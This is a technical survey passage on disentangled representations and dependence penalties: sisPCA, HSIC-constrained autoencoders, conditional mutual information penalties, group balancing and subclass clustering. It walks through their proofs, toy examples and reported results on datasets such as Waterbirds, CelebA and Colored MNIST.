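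The published algorithm subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} Z_c Z_c^\top$ instead of $\lambda Z_c Z_c^\top$. The factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ comes from writing the objective as a sum over blocks, which counts each pair of blocks twice. But updating one block changes both copies of the pair, so the update needs the full $\lambda$. As printed, the algorithm solves the problem with half the stated penalty. If the software does the same, a reported $\lambda$ of 10 corresponds to 5 in the objective.

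### What is proved and what is conjectured

An exact update never lowers the objective, and the objective is bounded above because the projections have fixed length, so its value converges. The algorithm may still not find the best solution, since it can stop at a point that no update of a single block can improve.

A toy problem from Su and colleagues shows how this can happen. The data vary along only one axis, and two blocks of one dimension each have the same target, except that the second target's kernel is $c$ times the first's. Let $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, be the squared components of the two blocks' directions along that axis. Up to a constant factor, the objective is

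$$a + c\,b - \lambda\, a b .$$

With a weak penalty, both blocks use the axis and $a = b = 1$. When $\lambda$ exceeds both 1 and $c$, there are two local optima. One gives the axis to the first block, with a value of 1, and the other gives it to the second, with a value of $c$. If $c = 1$, they are equally good. If $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 3$, the first optimum is half as good as the second, but the algorithm cannot leave it because raising $b$ while $a = 1$ lowers the objective by $3 - 2 = 1$ per unit.

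Which optimum is reached then depends on the order of updates. Starting from the supervised PCA solution $a = b = 1$, updating the weaker first block before the second sets $a$ to 0 and leads to the better optimum, while the reverse order leads to the worse one.

They conjecture that every local optimum is also global when the targets influence their blocks equally strongly. When the targets are unequal, they expect that comparing the strengths of their influence is enough to choose a good starting point and order. The toy problem and an analogy with known results on matrix factorisation support this, but there is still no proof and no guarantee for more than two blocks.

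### What a linear kernel misses

A penalty of zero means only that the blocks are uncorrelated. If three samples have the values $-1$, 0 and 1 in the label block and their squares in the other block, as in the earlier example of zero covariance, the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$. With Gaussian kernels of width 1, the HSIC between the two blocks is 0.031, so a Gaussian penalty would detect the dependence.

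The same limitation probably appears in Su and colleagues' experiment on real data, which separated age from cancer type. They used measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, at 5,000 sites in 9,725 tumours. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowered the linear HSIC between the blocks from 189.7 to 0.0002, but the Gaussian HSIC fell only from 0.0065 to 0.0007. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 lowered the linear value another eightfold but left the Gaussian value unchanged. For independent blocks, the Gaussian estimate would average at most about $1/n$, or 0.0001, so some nonlinear dependence probably remained. Su and colleagues conclude that the linear kernel is less of a problem in practice because the two measures fall together, but they did so only between $\lambda = 0$ and 1.

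The penalty removed much of the age information from the cancer block. The strongest rank correlation between age and any axis of that block fell from 0.233 to 0.103. At $\lambda = 10$ this correlation was slightly higher, at 0.115, and the cancer types were less clearly separated than without a penalty.

Su and colleagues also offer a version with a universal kernel, usually the Gaussian. The projections remain linear, but the penalty is no longer a quadratic function of each projection, so eigendecomposition cannot solve it. They instead use gradient descent, which has no convergence guarantee here, and restore the orthonormal columns after each step. They found many local optima and had to tune the learning rate and stopping rule extensively. Gaussian HSIC values tend to be smaller than linear ones, so this version generally needs a larger $\lambda$.

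They estimate that a straightforward Gaussian implementation takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, compared with $n^2$ for the linear version. Lopez and colleagues compute the same quantity in time proportional to $n^2$, because computing the trace requires only the sum of the entrywise products of two centred tables. Even so, a similarity table for the 19,053 cells in the malaria dataset below has 363 million entries. The linear penalty doesn't require such a table, and computing $Z_y^\top Z_c$ takes time proportional to $n$.

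### A residual block without a target

sisPCA can add a residual block $Z_n$ to capture variation that no target describes. Its target kernel is the identity matrix, which treats each sample as similar only to itself, so the block has to reconstruct all samples individually. The reward for this block is the same as in ordinary PCA. The independence penalty discourages overlap between this block and the others, whereas the group-aware autoencoder does not apply its independence penalty to the residual.

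Su and colleagues warn of an identifiability problem, however. Unlabelled factors that belong in the residual can end up in the supervised blocks. For a single continuous target $y$ and a one-dimensional block, they show that the reward is equivalent to minimising

$$\lVert y - X u \rVert^2 + \lVert X - X u u^\top \rVert_F^2$$

over unit vectors $u$. The first term makes the block match the target, but the second makes it reconstruct the whole dataset, including factors that have nothing to do with the target.

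Suppose that there are two features, $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = y + 3r$, where $y$ is the target, $r$ is an unlabelled factor independent of it, and both have variance 1. The ideal split is $z_y = x_1 = y$, with a residual proportional to $x_2 - x_1 = 3r$. But the direction with the highest reward weights each feature by its covariance with the target. Both covariances are 1, so the label block becomes

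$$z_y = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{2y + 3r}{\sqrt 2} ,$$

and 69% of its variance comes from $r$. The penalty does not correct this. The residual can be $z_n = (9y - 6r)/\sqrt{125}$, which has no covariance with $z_y$ because $2 \cdot 9 - 3 \cdot 6 = 0$. The ideal split has zero penalty too, but its label block has only half the reward. Its residual has more variance, but the reward for variance grows in proportion to $n$, whereas the reward for matching the target grows with $n^2$. From four samples on, the mixed split therefore scores higher.

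If $y$ and $r$ are normally distributed, the two mixed blocks are fully independent, so a Gaussian kernel would not help either. Giving $r$ a label and its own supervised block does help. With a strong penalty, the best label block is then about $0.90y - 0.30r$, and $r$'s share of its variance falls to about 10%.

### Recovering three planted subspaces

Su and colleagues tested the full arrangement, with two supervised blocks and a residual, on simulated data. The tutorial *Recovering supervised and unsupervised subspaces in simulated data* contains the code. Each of 2,000 points has six coordinates. The first two place it in one of two overlapping clusters, the next two in a square, and the last two on a noisy ring. A random matrix mixes the six coordinates into 20 features. The method receives the cluster labels and the positions in the square, but nothing about the ring.

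The square dominates these features because the code divides each coordinate by its variance instead of its standard deviation before mixing, so the coordinates that varied least end up with the most variance. The square's coordinates have about 21 times the variance of the cluster coordinates and six times that of the ring coordinates.

Ordinary PCA mostly recovered the square. Supervised PCA did no better, and even its cluster block mainly showed positions in the square, much as $r$ dominated the label block in the example above. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, sisPCA separated the clusters from the square and recovered the ring in the residual, though the ring's second axis also contained some cluster information. The sisPCA cluster block was nearly a line. Its first axis spans several units in Su and colleagues' published plot, and its second only a few hundredths. This fits the reconstruction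 argument, since two category means need only one direction.

The Gaussian version did worse, even with $\lambda = 30$. Traces of the square remained in the cluster block, and the ring collapsed to one dimension. The tutorial marks it as not recommended. The only evidence in this experiment is scatter plots, with no numerical measure of recovery.

### Breast-cancer features

The next test used 30 measurements of cell nuclei from images of 569 breast tumours. Su and colleagues built one block for the size of the nuclei, with two measurements of radius as its target, and another for their shape, with two measurements of symmetry as its target. They used the other 26 measurements as input and kept the diagnosis, benign or malignant, for evaluation only.

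The measure was the silhouette score. For each sample, let $a$ be the mean distance to the other samples with the same diagnosis and $b$ the mean distance to those with the other diagnosis. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. It approaches 1 for compact, well-separated groups and is near 0 when they overlap. Su and colleagues report these values:

| Method | Size block | Shape block |
|---|---|---|
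| Supervised PCA | 0.470 | 0.408 |
| sisPCA, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.516 | 0.034 |
| Target measurements alone | 0.457 | 0.092 |

Without the penalty, the shape block separated the diagnoses far better than its target, the symmetry measurements, so it had evidently picked up information about size. The penalty removed this information and left the block slightly less informative than the target. The paper concludes that the size of the nuclei is more informative about the diagnosis than their shape, and the scores of the raw measurements support this. An analyst who relied on supervised PCA, which has no such penalty, would have overestimated how informative shape is.

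They also measured the angles between the blocks and combined them into a Grassmann distance, the square root of the sum of the squared angles. This distance rose from 1.493 to 2.710. The maximum for two three-dimensional blocks is $\sqrt3 \cdot \pi/2 \approx 2.72$, so the blocks were almost completely uncorrelated.

Ordinary PCA scored 0.294, but this can't be fairly compared with the other methods' scores because the code in the sispca tutorial rescales the PCA components to equal variance before computing the score, while the other methods' components keep their original variances. The reason for choosing radius and symmetry, that they were supposedly the two largest contributors to the first principal component, is also doubtful because the code reads the contributions from the columns of a matrix that stores them in its rows. Neither mistake affects the comparison between supervised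 PCA and sisPCA.

### The HSIC-constrained variational autoencoder

The nonlinear counterpart of sisPCA is the HSIC-constrained variational autoencoder of Lopez and colleagues. A variational autoencoder is a neural network whose encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over codes. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. This bound is higher when reconstruction is good and the codes stay close to a simple assumed distribution, in which the blocks are usually independent. The learned blocks can still be dependent, because the encoder only approximates the distribution over codes that the model implies.

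Lopez and colleagues therefore subtract $\lambda$ times an HSIC from the bound. The HSIC can measure dependence between two blocks of the code, or between a block and a recorded nuisance such as lighting. Because HSIC is never negative, the result is still a valid but looser lower bound. They use a Gaussian kernel and set its width to the median distance between points.

They tested the method on photographs of 38 people under varied lighting, treating light direction as the nuisance variable. A linear regression on the code predicted this direction with an average error of 2.6 degrees without the penalty and 28.0 degrees with it, compared with 19.9 degrees for an earlier method that only used five lighting groups. People could be identified from the code with 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for the earlier method. However, a logistic regression still predicted the correct lighting group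 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the earlier method, so the code retained much of the lighting information.

### Malaria in liver cells

The comparison between the linear and nonlinear methods used the activity of 2,000 genes in 19,053 mouse liver cells. The cells came from uninfected mice and from mice at five times between 2 and 36 hours after malaria infection. The two targets were whether a cell contained a parasite and the time point. Su and colleagues wanted to distinguish the genes involved in harbouring the parasite from those whose activity changes over time in all cells.

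They wrote their own version of the HSIC-constrained autoencoder, with additional networks that predict the two targets from their blocks. They projected each block to two dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method for plotting data, and computed silhouette scores there. High values are desirable in the first and third columns, and low values in the second:

| Method | Infection in infection block | Time in infection block | Time in time block |
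|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | −0.014 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Supervised PCA | 0.207 | −0.029 | 0.348 |
| sisPCA | 0.235 | −0.028 | 0.355 |
| Autoencoder with predictors, no HSIC | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.479 |
| HSIC-constrained autoencoder | −0.015 | 0.015 | 0.582 |
| The same, adapted to gene counts | 0.233 | not given | 0.634 |

PCA has only one block, which mostly reflects time. sisPCA was much better than the general-purpose autoencoder at separating infected from uninfected cells, but the autoencoder was better at separating time points. The last row shows that nonlinearity explains little of the autoencoder's weakness on infection. When Su and colleagues gave it the unnormalised gene counts and a suitable probability model for them, it separated infected from uninfected cells as well as sisPCA did, and it was still much better at separating time points. They suspect that infection slightly raises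 a cell's total RNA, which normalisation hides.

Most of sisPCA's advantage over PCA came from the targets, since supervised PCA already had most of it. The penalty added 0.028 to the infection score and left the silhouette score for time in the infection block unchanged, although Su and colleagues report that cells from different time points are more thoroughly mixed in the plots of that block. The silhouette score is a poor test of leakage because time points can overlap heavily, with a score near zero, while a classifier still predicts them well above chance.

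The penalty's effect on the time block is too small to interpret. In the tutorial *Disentangling infection-induced changes in the single-cell atlas of the Plasmodium liver stage*, the penalty lowered the time score from 0.363 to 0.348, whereas the paper reports a small increase.

The Grassmann distance between the blocks rose from 3.771 with supervised PCA to 4.824 with sisPCA, close to the maximum of 4.97 for blocks of ten dimensions. But the angles used to calculate this distance don't reflect variance. The infection block has only about two dimensions with appreciable variance, so most of the ten angles involve axes with almost no variance.

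A linear block has the advantage that its weights show how much each gene contributes. The genes with the largest positive weights on the first axis of the infection block included *Cxcl10*, a known marker of the immune response. The top genes were similar for every value of $\lambda$ that Su and colleagues tried, including zero, because the penalty mainly changed the second axis. The list of genes therefore results as much from supervised PCA as from the independence penalty.

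## Correlated attributes and conditional independence

The label block and the background block can be both complete and independent of each other only if the label and the background are independent in the training data. Darbinyan and colleagues met this condition by balancing the groups. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that blocks cannot have both properties when the data are correlated, and proposed a weaker kind of independence that is compatible with completeness.

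### Why independent blocks lose information

By their proposition, if a label $y$ and a background $c$ share information ($I(y;c) > 0$) but the blocks $z_y$ and $z_c$ share none, then at least one block fails to determine its own attribute.

The published proof adds and subtracts the information shared among four variables, but a shorter one is enough. Suppose that both blocks are complete, so $z_y$ determines the label and $z_c$ determines the background. The label is then a function of $z_y$, and applying a function to a variable cannot add information about anything else. The label therefore tells us no more about the background than $z_y$ does. By the same argument, the background tells us no more about $z_y$ than $z_c$ does. Together,

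$$I(y; c) \;\le\; I(z_y; c) \;\le\; I(z_y; z_c).$$

If $I(y;c)$ is positive, so is $I(z_y; z_c)$, and the blocks are not independent.

The same reasoning shows how much information has to go. Write $H(y \mid z_y)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z_y$ is known, which is zero for a complete block. Allowing for incomplete blocks adds one such term for each:

$$I(y; c) \;\le\; I(z_y; z_c) + H(y \mid z_y) + H(c \mid z_c).$$

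In the original Waterbirds training set, the left side of the inequality is 0.54 bits. If the penalty brought $I(z_y; z_c)$ to zero, the two blocks together would lose at least 0.54 bits of information about their own attributes, out of 0.78 bits for the label and 0.82 for the background. The inequality doesn't determine which block loses them, so the loss may fall on the label block, which the classifier uses.

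### A Gaussian example

Funke and colleagues work out the consequences for a case simple enough to solve exactly. Let $y$ and $c$ be normally distributed numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. The model receives a noisy reading of each,

$$x_y = y + n_y, \qquad x_c = c + n_c,$$

and has to estimate both $y$ and $c$. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.01, but its results correspond to 0.1, which is the value used here.

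With supervision alone, the best estimate of $y$ is $0.81\,x_y + 0.14\,x_c$. The reading $x_c$ helps correct some of the noise in $x_y$ because $c$ usually resembles $y$. Without that noise, $x_c$ would not improve the estimate.

A mutual information penalty forces the two blocks to be uncorrelated, which for Gaussian variables means they are independent. Because the readings are correlated, each block has to subtract part of the other reading, and the best estimate becomes $1.07\,x_y - 0.46\,x_c$.

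The third method penalises the mutual information that remains between the blocks once one of the attributes is known. Its solution uses only $x_y$. This table shows the share of the variance of $y$ and $c$ that each method explains:

| Method | Estimate of $y$ | Training, correlation 0.8 | Test, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | $0.81\,x_y + 0.14\,x_c$ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| MI penalty | $1.07\,x_y - 0.46\,x_c$ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
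| Conditional MI penalty | $0.91\,x_y$ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The paper gives the last solution as $x_y$, which would explain 90.0%. Dividing $x_y$ by 1.1 to allow for the noise gives the 90.9% in the paper's table.

The conditional solution explains one point less than supervision alone in training, but 3.3 points more when the correlation vanishes. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, supervision alone would explain only 83.3%, while the conditional solution would still explain 90.9% because it never uses $x_c$.

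The MI penalty does worse than no penalty in both columns. It doesn't even produce independent blocks in general. The subtraction cancels a correlation of 0.8. When the test data lack this correlation, the subtraction makes the blocks correlate at −0.73.

### Independence within each label value

The conditional penalty uses conditional mutual information (CMI), the average dependence between the blocks within each value of an attribute:

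$$I(z_y; z_c \mid y) = \sum_v p(y = v)\; I(z_y; z_c \mid y = v).$$

On Waterbirds, the conditional penalty measures dependence separately among waterbirds and among landbirds. If $z_y$ contains only the label, it is constant within each class and so independent of $z_c$. The penalty for a perfect separation is therefore zero, however strongly bird type and background are correlated.

If the label block $z_y$ also contains the background, both $z_y$ and the background block $z_c$ distinguish waterbirds on land from those on water. $I(z_y; z_c \mid y)$ is then positive, at 0.29 bits on the original training set. Conditioning on the background instead would miss this leak, because $z_c$ would be constant, but requiring independence under that condition keeps label information out of $z_c$. Funke and colleagues therefore impose both $I(z_y; z_c \mid y) = 0$ and $I(z_y; z_c \mid c) = 0$.

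In the Gaussian example, the two conditions together are strict enough to prevent the blocks from mixing readings, though either condition alone would allow it. Let the blocks be $z_y = a\,x_y + b\,x_c$ and $z_c = p\,x_y + q\,x_c$. Given $y$, $x_y$ varies only through its noise, with variance 0.1, while $x_c$ has variance 0.46 because $c$ is still partly uncertain. The covariance of the blocks is therefore $0.1\,ap + 0.46\,bq$ given $y$, and $0.46\,ap + 0.1\,bq$ given $c$. Both are zero only if $ap = 0$ and $bq = 0$, so each block uses a single reading unless one block is empty. The supervised loss then assigns each reading to the right block.

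For images there is no such formula, so Funke and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to detect the dependence. A training step for the label goes as follows:

1. Take the images in the batch that share one label value, such as all the waterbirds.
2. Keep the pairs $(z_y, z_c)$ that come from the same image as real examples.
3. Shuffle the $z_c$ values among these images to produce fake examples, in which the blocks are independent given the label.
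4. Train the discriminator to tell real pairs from fake ones, and train the encoder to make it fail.

If $D$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a pair being real, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}} \log D(z_y, z_c) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}} \log\big(1 - D(z_y, z_c)\big),$$

while the encoder minimises the same quantity along with the classification losses. When even the best discriminator can only guess, the blocks are conditionally independent. The procedure repeats for every value of every attribute, so its cost grows with the number of values, and it does not work for continuous attributes.

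Shuffling across the whole batch instead would give the ordinary MI penalty. HSIC could replace the discriminator in either version. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) develops a measure of conditional dependence and notes that for a categorical label the obvious approach is to measure ordinary dependence within each label value. For the group-aware autoencoder, this would mean computing the HSIC penalty once among waterbirds and once among landbirds. Small batches would be a problem, because a random batch of 100 images from the Waterbirds training set has about 23 waterbirds, only one of them on land.

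Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that whether to condition on the label depends on how the data arose. They consider predictors whose output never changes when the spurious attribute of an input changes. If the label causes the features, as a bird's type determines how it looks, the prediction must be independent of the attribute given the label. If the features cause the label, as a review's text determines how many readers find it helpful, and a common cause links the label and the attribute, the prediction must be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label. The two requirements are generally incompatible, and imposing the wrong one can discard useful information.

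Even the right conditional independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, which requires that a prediction stay the same when only the spurious attribute changes. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that a predictor can satisfy conditional independence and still be arbitrarily far from invariant. For example, let the background be 1 or −1, and multiply it by 1 if the bird faces left and by −1 if it faces right. If birds face either way equally often regardless of type and background, the product is independent of the background for each bird type, but changing the background of any image flips the product's sign.

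### Smiling men and other rare combinations

Funke and colleagues also ran experiments with binary attributes and added noise, where the conditional solution stayed accurate as the correlation changed. They used the known correct encoder instead of training one, and checked that a discriminator could not do better than chance. This shows that the correct encoder satisfies the penalty, but not that training would find it.

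The encoder was trained on pairs of partly hidden handwritten 3s and 8s, and the left and right digits usually matched in the training data. When the matching changed, the encoder lost accuracy if it had been trained with supervision alone or with the MI penalty, whereas the conditional penalty gave more consistent results.

The more realistic test used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes. Funke and colleagues selected images so that being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. Most men in the 10,260 training images were smiling and most women were not. A small network with two blocks of five numbers each had to predict both attributes. Its error rates on validation images with the same correlation were:

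| Method | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| MI penalty | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Conditional MI penalty | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

The conditional penalty nearly halved the error rate on non-smiling men, from 49% to 25%. The MI penalty reduced it to 26%, so the improvement on this group does not depend on conditioning. In the common groups, however, the MI penalty led to about three times as many errors as the conditional penalty.

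The Gaussian example explains this pattern. An estimate that subtracts part of the other attribute is more confident when the attributes disagree and less confident when they agree, so it does better on the rare combinations and worse on the common ones. Worst-group accuracy was 51% with supervision alone, 72% with the MI penalty and 75% with the conditional penalty, so this measure alone would not have shown most of the advantage of conditioning.

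The conditional penalty did not fully remove reliance on the correlation, since errors were still two to three times as frequent in the rare groups as in the common ones. On images with CelebA's natural mix of attributes, errors on non-smiling men fell from 51% to 29%.

The method can use images that have only one of the two labels, because shuffling within one attribute doesn't require a label for the other. It still did better than the other two methods when the correlation changed, even with as few as 513 labels per attribute, 5% of the original number.

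### Balancing the groups instead

Group balancing removes the premise of the proposition, because it makes $I(y;c)$ zero.

Repeating the rare images to balance the data also means that a leak no longer lowers the label loss. A conditional penalty leaves the data unchanged, so the background still predicts the label, and the penalty has to outweigh the benefit of using the background. However, the conditional penalty does not require repeating the rare images many times.

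Both remedies need at least some rare images, such as waterbirds on land. If every waterbird in the training set were on water, conditioning would fail, just as balancing would, because the background would not vary among waterbirds and a discriminator could not detect that it had leaked.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested when balancing the data is enough. They trained networks to tell small digits from large ones in images with a band of red or blue noise at the top. The colour strongly predicted the label in the original training data. On test data without this correlation, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.0%, and another classifier could predict the colour from the representation with 99.6% accuracy. After balancing, worst-group accuracy was 83.6%, and the colour could no longer be predicted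 from the representation. Adding a conditional independence penalty on the predictions changed little.

In a variant of this experiment, the conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy when balancing the data had failed. The noise was blue if the digit belonged to one class or if a second attribute was present, and red otherwise. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the label and the second attribute, but this left the label and the colour unbalanced, since red noise still appeared only on digits of the other class. On test images without this link, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The conditional penalty raised it markedly because it prevents the prediction from varying with the second attribute among digits of the same class, and within the other class that attribute alone determines the colour.

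An unlabelled third factor reversed the advantage of adding the conditional penalty. Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position correlated with both the label and the colour, then balanced the data only for label and colour. On test data without the correlations, worst-group accuracy was 55.5% with balancing alone and fell to chance when they added the conditional penalty. They suspect that the penalty drove the network to rely only on the cross.

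Combining resampling with an independence penalty can also do harm when the features cause the label. For predicting whether readers would find a review helpful, the appropriate penalty is unconditional. Schrouff and colleagues found that this penalty worked better on the original data than on balanced data. Resampling by the label had created a dependence between the spurious attribute and the useful parts of the text, so the penalty removed some of the useful information.

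### Subclasses hidden inside a label

An unlabelled factor can also distinguish subclasses within a label. "Waterbird" covers gulls, puffins and mallards, and in ordinary photographs mallards might stand on land more often than puffins. A classifier trained only on the broad labels can do much worse on some of these subclasses than on others. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) calls this problem hidden stratification and explains it using a model in which the label may depend on only some of an object's attributes.

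Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, show that conditioning on the label fails if its subclasses correlate with the background. Their proposition has the same form as that of Funke and colleagues, but applies within a label value. If the subclass $m$ satisfies $I(m; c \mid y) > 0$ and the blocks $z_y$ and $z_c$ are independent given the label, then $z_y$ loses information about the subclass or $z_c$ loses information about the background.

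The short proof also applies here. If $z_y$ determined the subclass and $z_c$ determined the background, then among images with the same label, the two blocks would share at least as much information as the subclass and the background do.

Their version of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, is built to have this problem. The task is to classify each digit as even (2, 4 or 8) or odd (3 or 9). Each digit is red or blue, and all five digits are equally frequent. The last column of this table shows how the colours would change if the training data were resampled to make the four combinations of parity and colour equally frequent.

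| Digit | Parity | Red in the training data | Red after balancing parity and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | even | 10% | 16% |
| 4 | even | 90% | 94% |
| 8 | even | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | odd | 90% | 90% |
| 9 | odd | 10% | 10% |

Parity and colour are already almost independent. Their mutual information is only 0.01 bits, and exactly half of the odd digits are red. Within each parity, however, digit and colour have 0.50 bits of mutual information. Balancing the labelled groups would remove the dependence between parity and colour, but digit and colour would still share 0.51 bits within each parity.

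This hidden correlation makes background colour useful to a classifier. Hu and Chen cover part of each image, so a 3 can be hard to distinguish from an 8. If an ambiguous image is red, it is a 3 nine times out of ten, so "odd" is the better guess. In test data with the colours reversed, that guess is wrong nine times out of ten. A classifier can still learn to use colour from a training set balanced by label and background, because a red image that could be either digit would still be a 3 in 91% of cases. Balancing each digit by colour would solve the problem, but requires subclass labels.

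Under the proposition, if the background block keeps all its information about the colour, the label block must lose information about the digit. The classifier only needs the parity, so a label block with one value for all even digits and another for all odd digits would be enough, and it would satisfy every penalty. Such a block is hard to compute when the digit is partly hidden, because the encoder can then recognise parity only by recognising shapes that belong to particular digits, and those shapes correlate with colour.

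A linear encoder is even more constrained. Hu and Chen use a toy dataset in which the subclasses of one label lie at positions 0, 2 and 4 along an axis and those of the other at 1, 3 and 5. No linear map can merge the subclasses of each label while keeping the labels apart. The encoder therefore has to preserve position, but position correlates with the other attribute, so the penalty discourages preserving it. A linear autoencoder on a fixed representation could have the same problem if its training data had such correlations, even with balanced groups.

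### Finding the subclasses by clustering

If the subclasses were known, the remedy would be to shuffle the background blocks within each subclass instead of within each label value. Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, estimates the subclasses by clustering. It first trains an encoder with classification and reconstruction losses, then clusters the images within each label value by their label blocks. It estimates the number of clusters by proposing splits and merges and accepting those that fit the data better. A discriminator like that of Funke and colleagues then enforces independence within each cluster. After further training, CoDID repeats the clustering with the improved label blocks.

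Splitting one subclass across two clusters does less harm than combining two subclasses in one. After a split, the label block may retain some unnecessary background information, but it loses no necessary information, and the two clusters tend to move together and merge as training continues. If one cluster contains two subclasses with different backgrounds, the original problem returns inside that cluster. The penalty then makes their label blocks more alike, so the next round of clustering is even less likely to separate them.

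CoDID counters this by weighting the shuffled pairs. Suppose that a cluster contains equally many 3s and 9s, with 75% of the 3s red and 75% of the 9s blue. Red 3s make up 37.5% of the real pairs. Shuffling the colours makes all four combinations of digit and colour equally frequent, so red 3s fall to 25%, and the encoder could match the two distributions only by confusing the digits. Giving red 3s and blue 9s a weight of 1.5 and the other two combinations a weight of 0.5 restores the original proportions, so the discriminator no longer penalises the correlation between digit and colour.

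A small network learns the weights. CoDID makes a trial update of the encoder with the current weights, checks how well the resulting blocks predict the label and reconstruct the image, and adjusts the weights to improve both. The weights also help with clustering. Images in the same cluster that receive different weights for the same colour probably belong to different subclasses, so CoDID tries to separate them when it next splits the cluster.

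This criterion for the weights rewards keeping information but not removing the background. In principle, the weights could also let a real leak of background information go unpenalized. The network that computes them takes only the cluster, the background label and several losses as input, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Results when the correlation reverses

Hu and Chen compared CoDID with 13 other methods and with supervision alone, using the same basic network and five runs for each. On Colored MNIST, they tested with the training colours and with reversed colours, where, for example, 90% of the 3s were blue. Canine-BG consists of dogs pasted onto living rooms and forests, and the task is to distinguish ten working breeds from ten pet breeds. UCI-HAR contains accelerometer readings from smartphones that people wore at the waist during six activities, such as walking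 and sitting. Its second attribute is the person, and the test measures accuracy on people not in the training data.

| Method | Colored MNIST, same colours | Colored MNIST, reversed | Canine-BG, reversed | UCI-HAR, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 95.4% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| MI penalty | 67.8% | 56.9% | 52.3% | 74.9% |
| MI penalty conditional on labels | 70.9% | 58.5% | 53.0% | 71.4% |
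| REx | 96.0% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 73.7% |
| CoDID | 95.4% | 85.2% | 68.3% | 86.2% |

REx, the strongest competitor on the two image datasets shown, only encourages the classifier to have a similar loss for every value of the second attribute. It does not constrain the blocks.

On Colored MNIST, both forms of MI penalty did much worse than no penalty. With reversed colours, both scored below 60%, the score a classifier would get by always answering "even", since three of the five digits are even. They had already lost about 25 points with the training colours, so their main problem was missing information about the digits rather than reliance on colour.

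The theory predicts a loss of this kind but not its size, and training against a discriminator may have contributed. The toy data provide cleaner evidence. In a version with four attributes, two with hidden subclasses, Hu and Chen also trained a model with the true subclass labels. For one of the attributes with subclasses, conditioning on labels gave 51.0% accuracy, close to chance, under the training correlations, while conditioning on the true subclasses gave 99.9%. Without the correlations, the model with true subclasses scored 96.6%, compared with 93.0% for CoDID and 75.7% for supervision alone.

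Clustering once, with the correct number of clusters, scored 79.0% on Colored MNIST with reversed colours, no better than supervision alone. Repeating the clustering without the weights lowered the score to 77.6%, even though this version could adjust the number of clusters. Adding the weights raised it to 79.1%, and also using them to guide the splits, as the full method does, raised it to 85.2%. The full method assigned 82% of the images to the right digit, compared with 71% for the single clustering.

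The improvement on Canine-BG is larger but harder to attribute to hidden subclasses. In the training data, working breeds appear outdoors in 60 to 90% of images, depending on the breed, and pet breeds in 10 to 40%. Most of the dependence is therefore between the category and background labels, which share about 0.2 bits, compared with only 0.05 bits between breed and background within a category. Balancing the labelled groups would remove the larger part, but Hu and Chen did not compare CoDID with balancing. CoDID also assigned only 26% of the images to the right breed, so accurate recovery of the breeds cannot explain its gain of 12.7 points over supervision alone. Its clusters may have captured broader differences in appearance, or the reconstruction loss may have helped by preserving more information about the dogs.

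The true subclasses in UCI-HAR are unknown, and the correlations between people and activities occurred naturally. CoDID beat the next best method by 11.3 points, which is evidence that it generalises better to new people, but the experiment cannot show whether hidden correlations were the reason.

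## Comparing dependence penalties on medical images

HSIC is one way to penalise dependence between the label block and the background block. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared three other penalties on the same networks and data, alongside adversarial training and group balancing. One of these penalties, distance correlation, is closely related to HSIC, which they did not test.

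### Three datasets with a planted correlation

Each dataset has a binary label and a binary confounder, which plays the same role as the background in Waterbirds. In Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the label is whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), and the confounder is whether its strokes are thin or thick. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the label is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the confounder is the patient's sex. The third dataset consists of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The label is the presence of drusen, small deposits under the retina. Müller and Berens created an artificial confounder by filtering a narrow band of spatial frequencies out of some scans to imitate scanner noise.

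The training images were selected so that 95% came from two groups, such as men with an effusion and women without one, while each attribute remained evenly split. The two attributes therefore have a correlation of 0.9 and mutual information of 0.71 bits, compared with 0.87 and 0.54 bits in Waterbirds.

Unlike Darbinyan and colleagues, Müller and Berens trained the whole network. They used a small convolutional network for the digits and a ResNet-18 without pretraining for the medical images. The code has only four numbers, two for $z_y$ and two for $z_c$, and the loss is

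$$L = \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{CE}(W_y z_y, y) + \mathrm{CE}(W_c z_c, c)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Dep}(z_y, z_c).$$

This method has no residual block or reconstruction loss, so the encoder can discard anything that neither classifier needs. This makes separation easier than in the group-aware autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the whole representation.

Müller and Berens tested each model on the original test images, on a balanced selection, and on a selection with the correlation reversed, where 95% of the images come from the two groups that were rare in training. They trained five models per method by cross-validation and reported the averages.

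### Distance correlation, MINE, MMD and adversarial training

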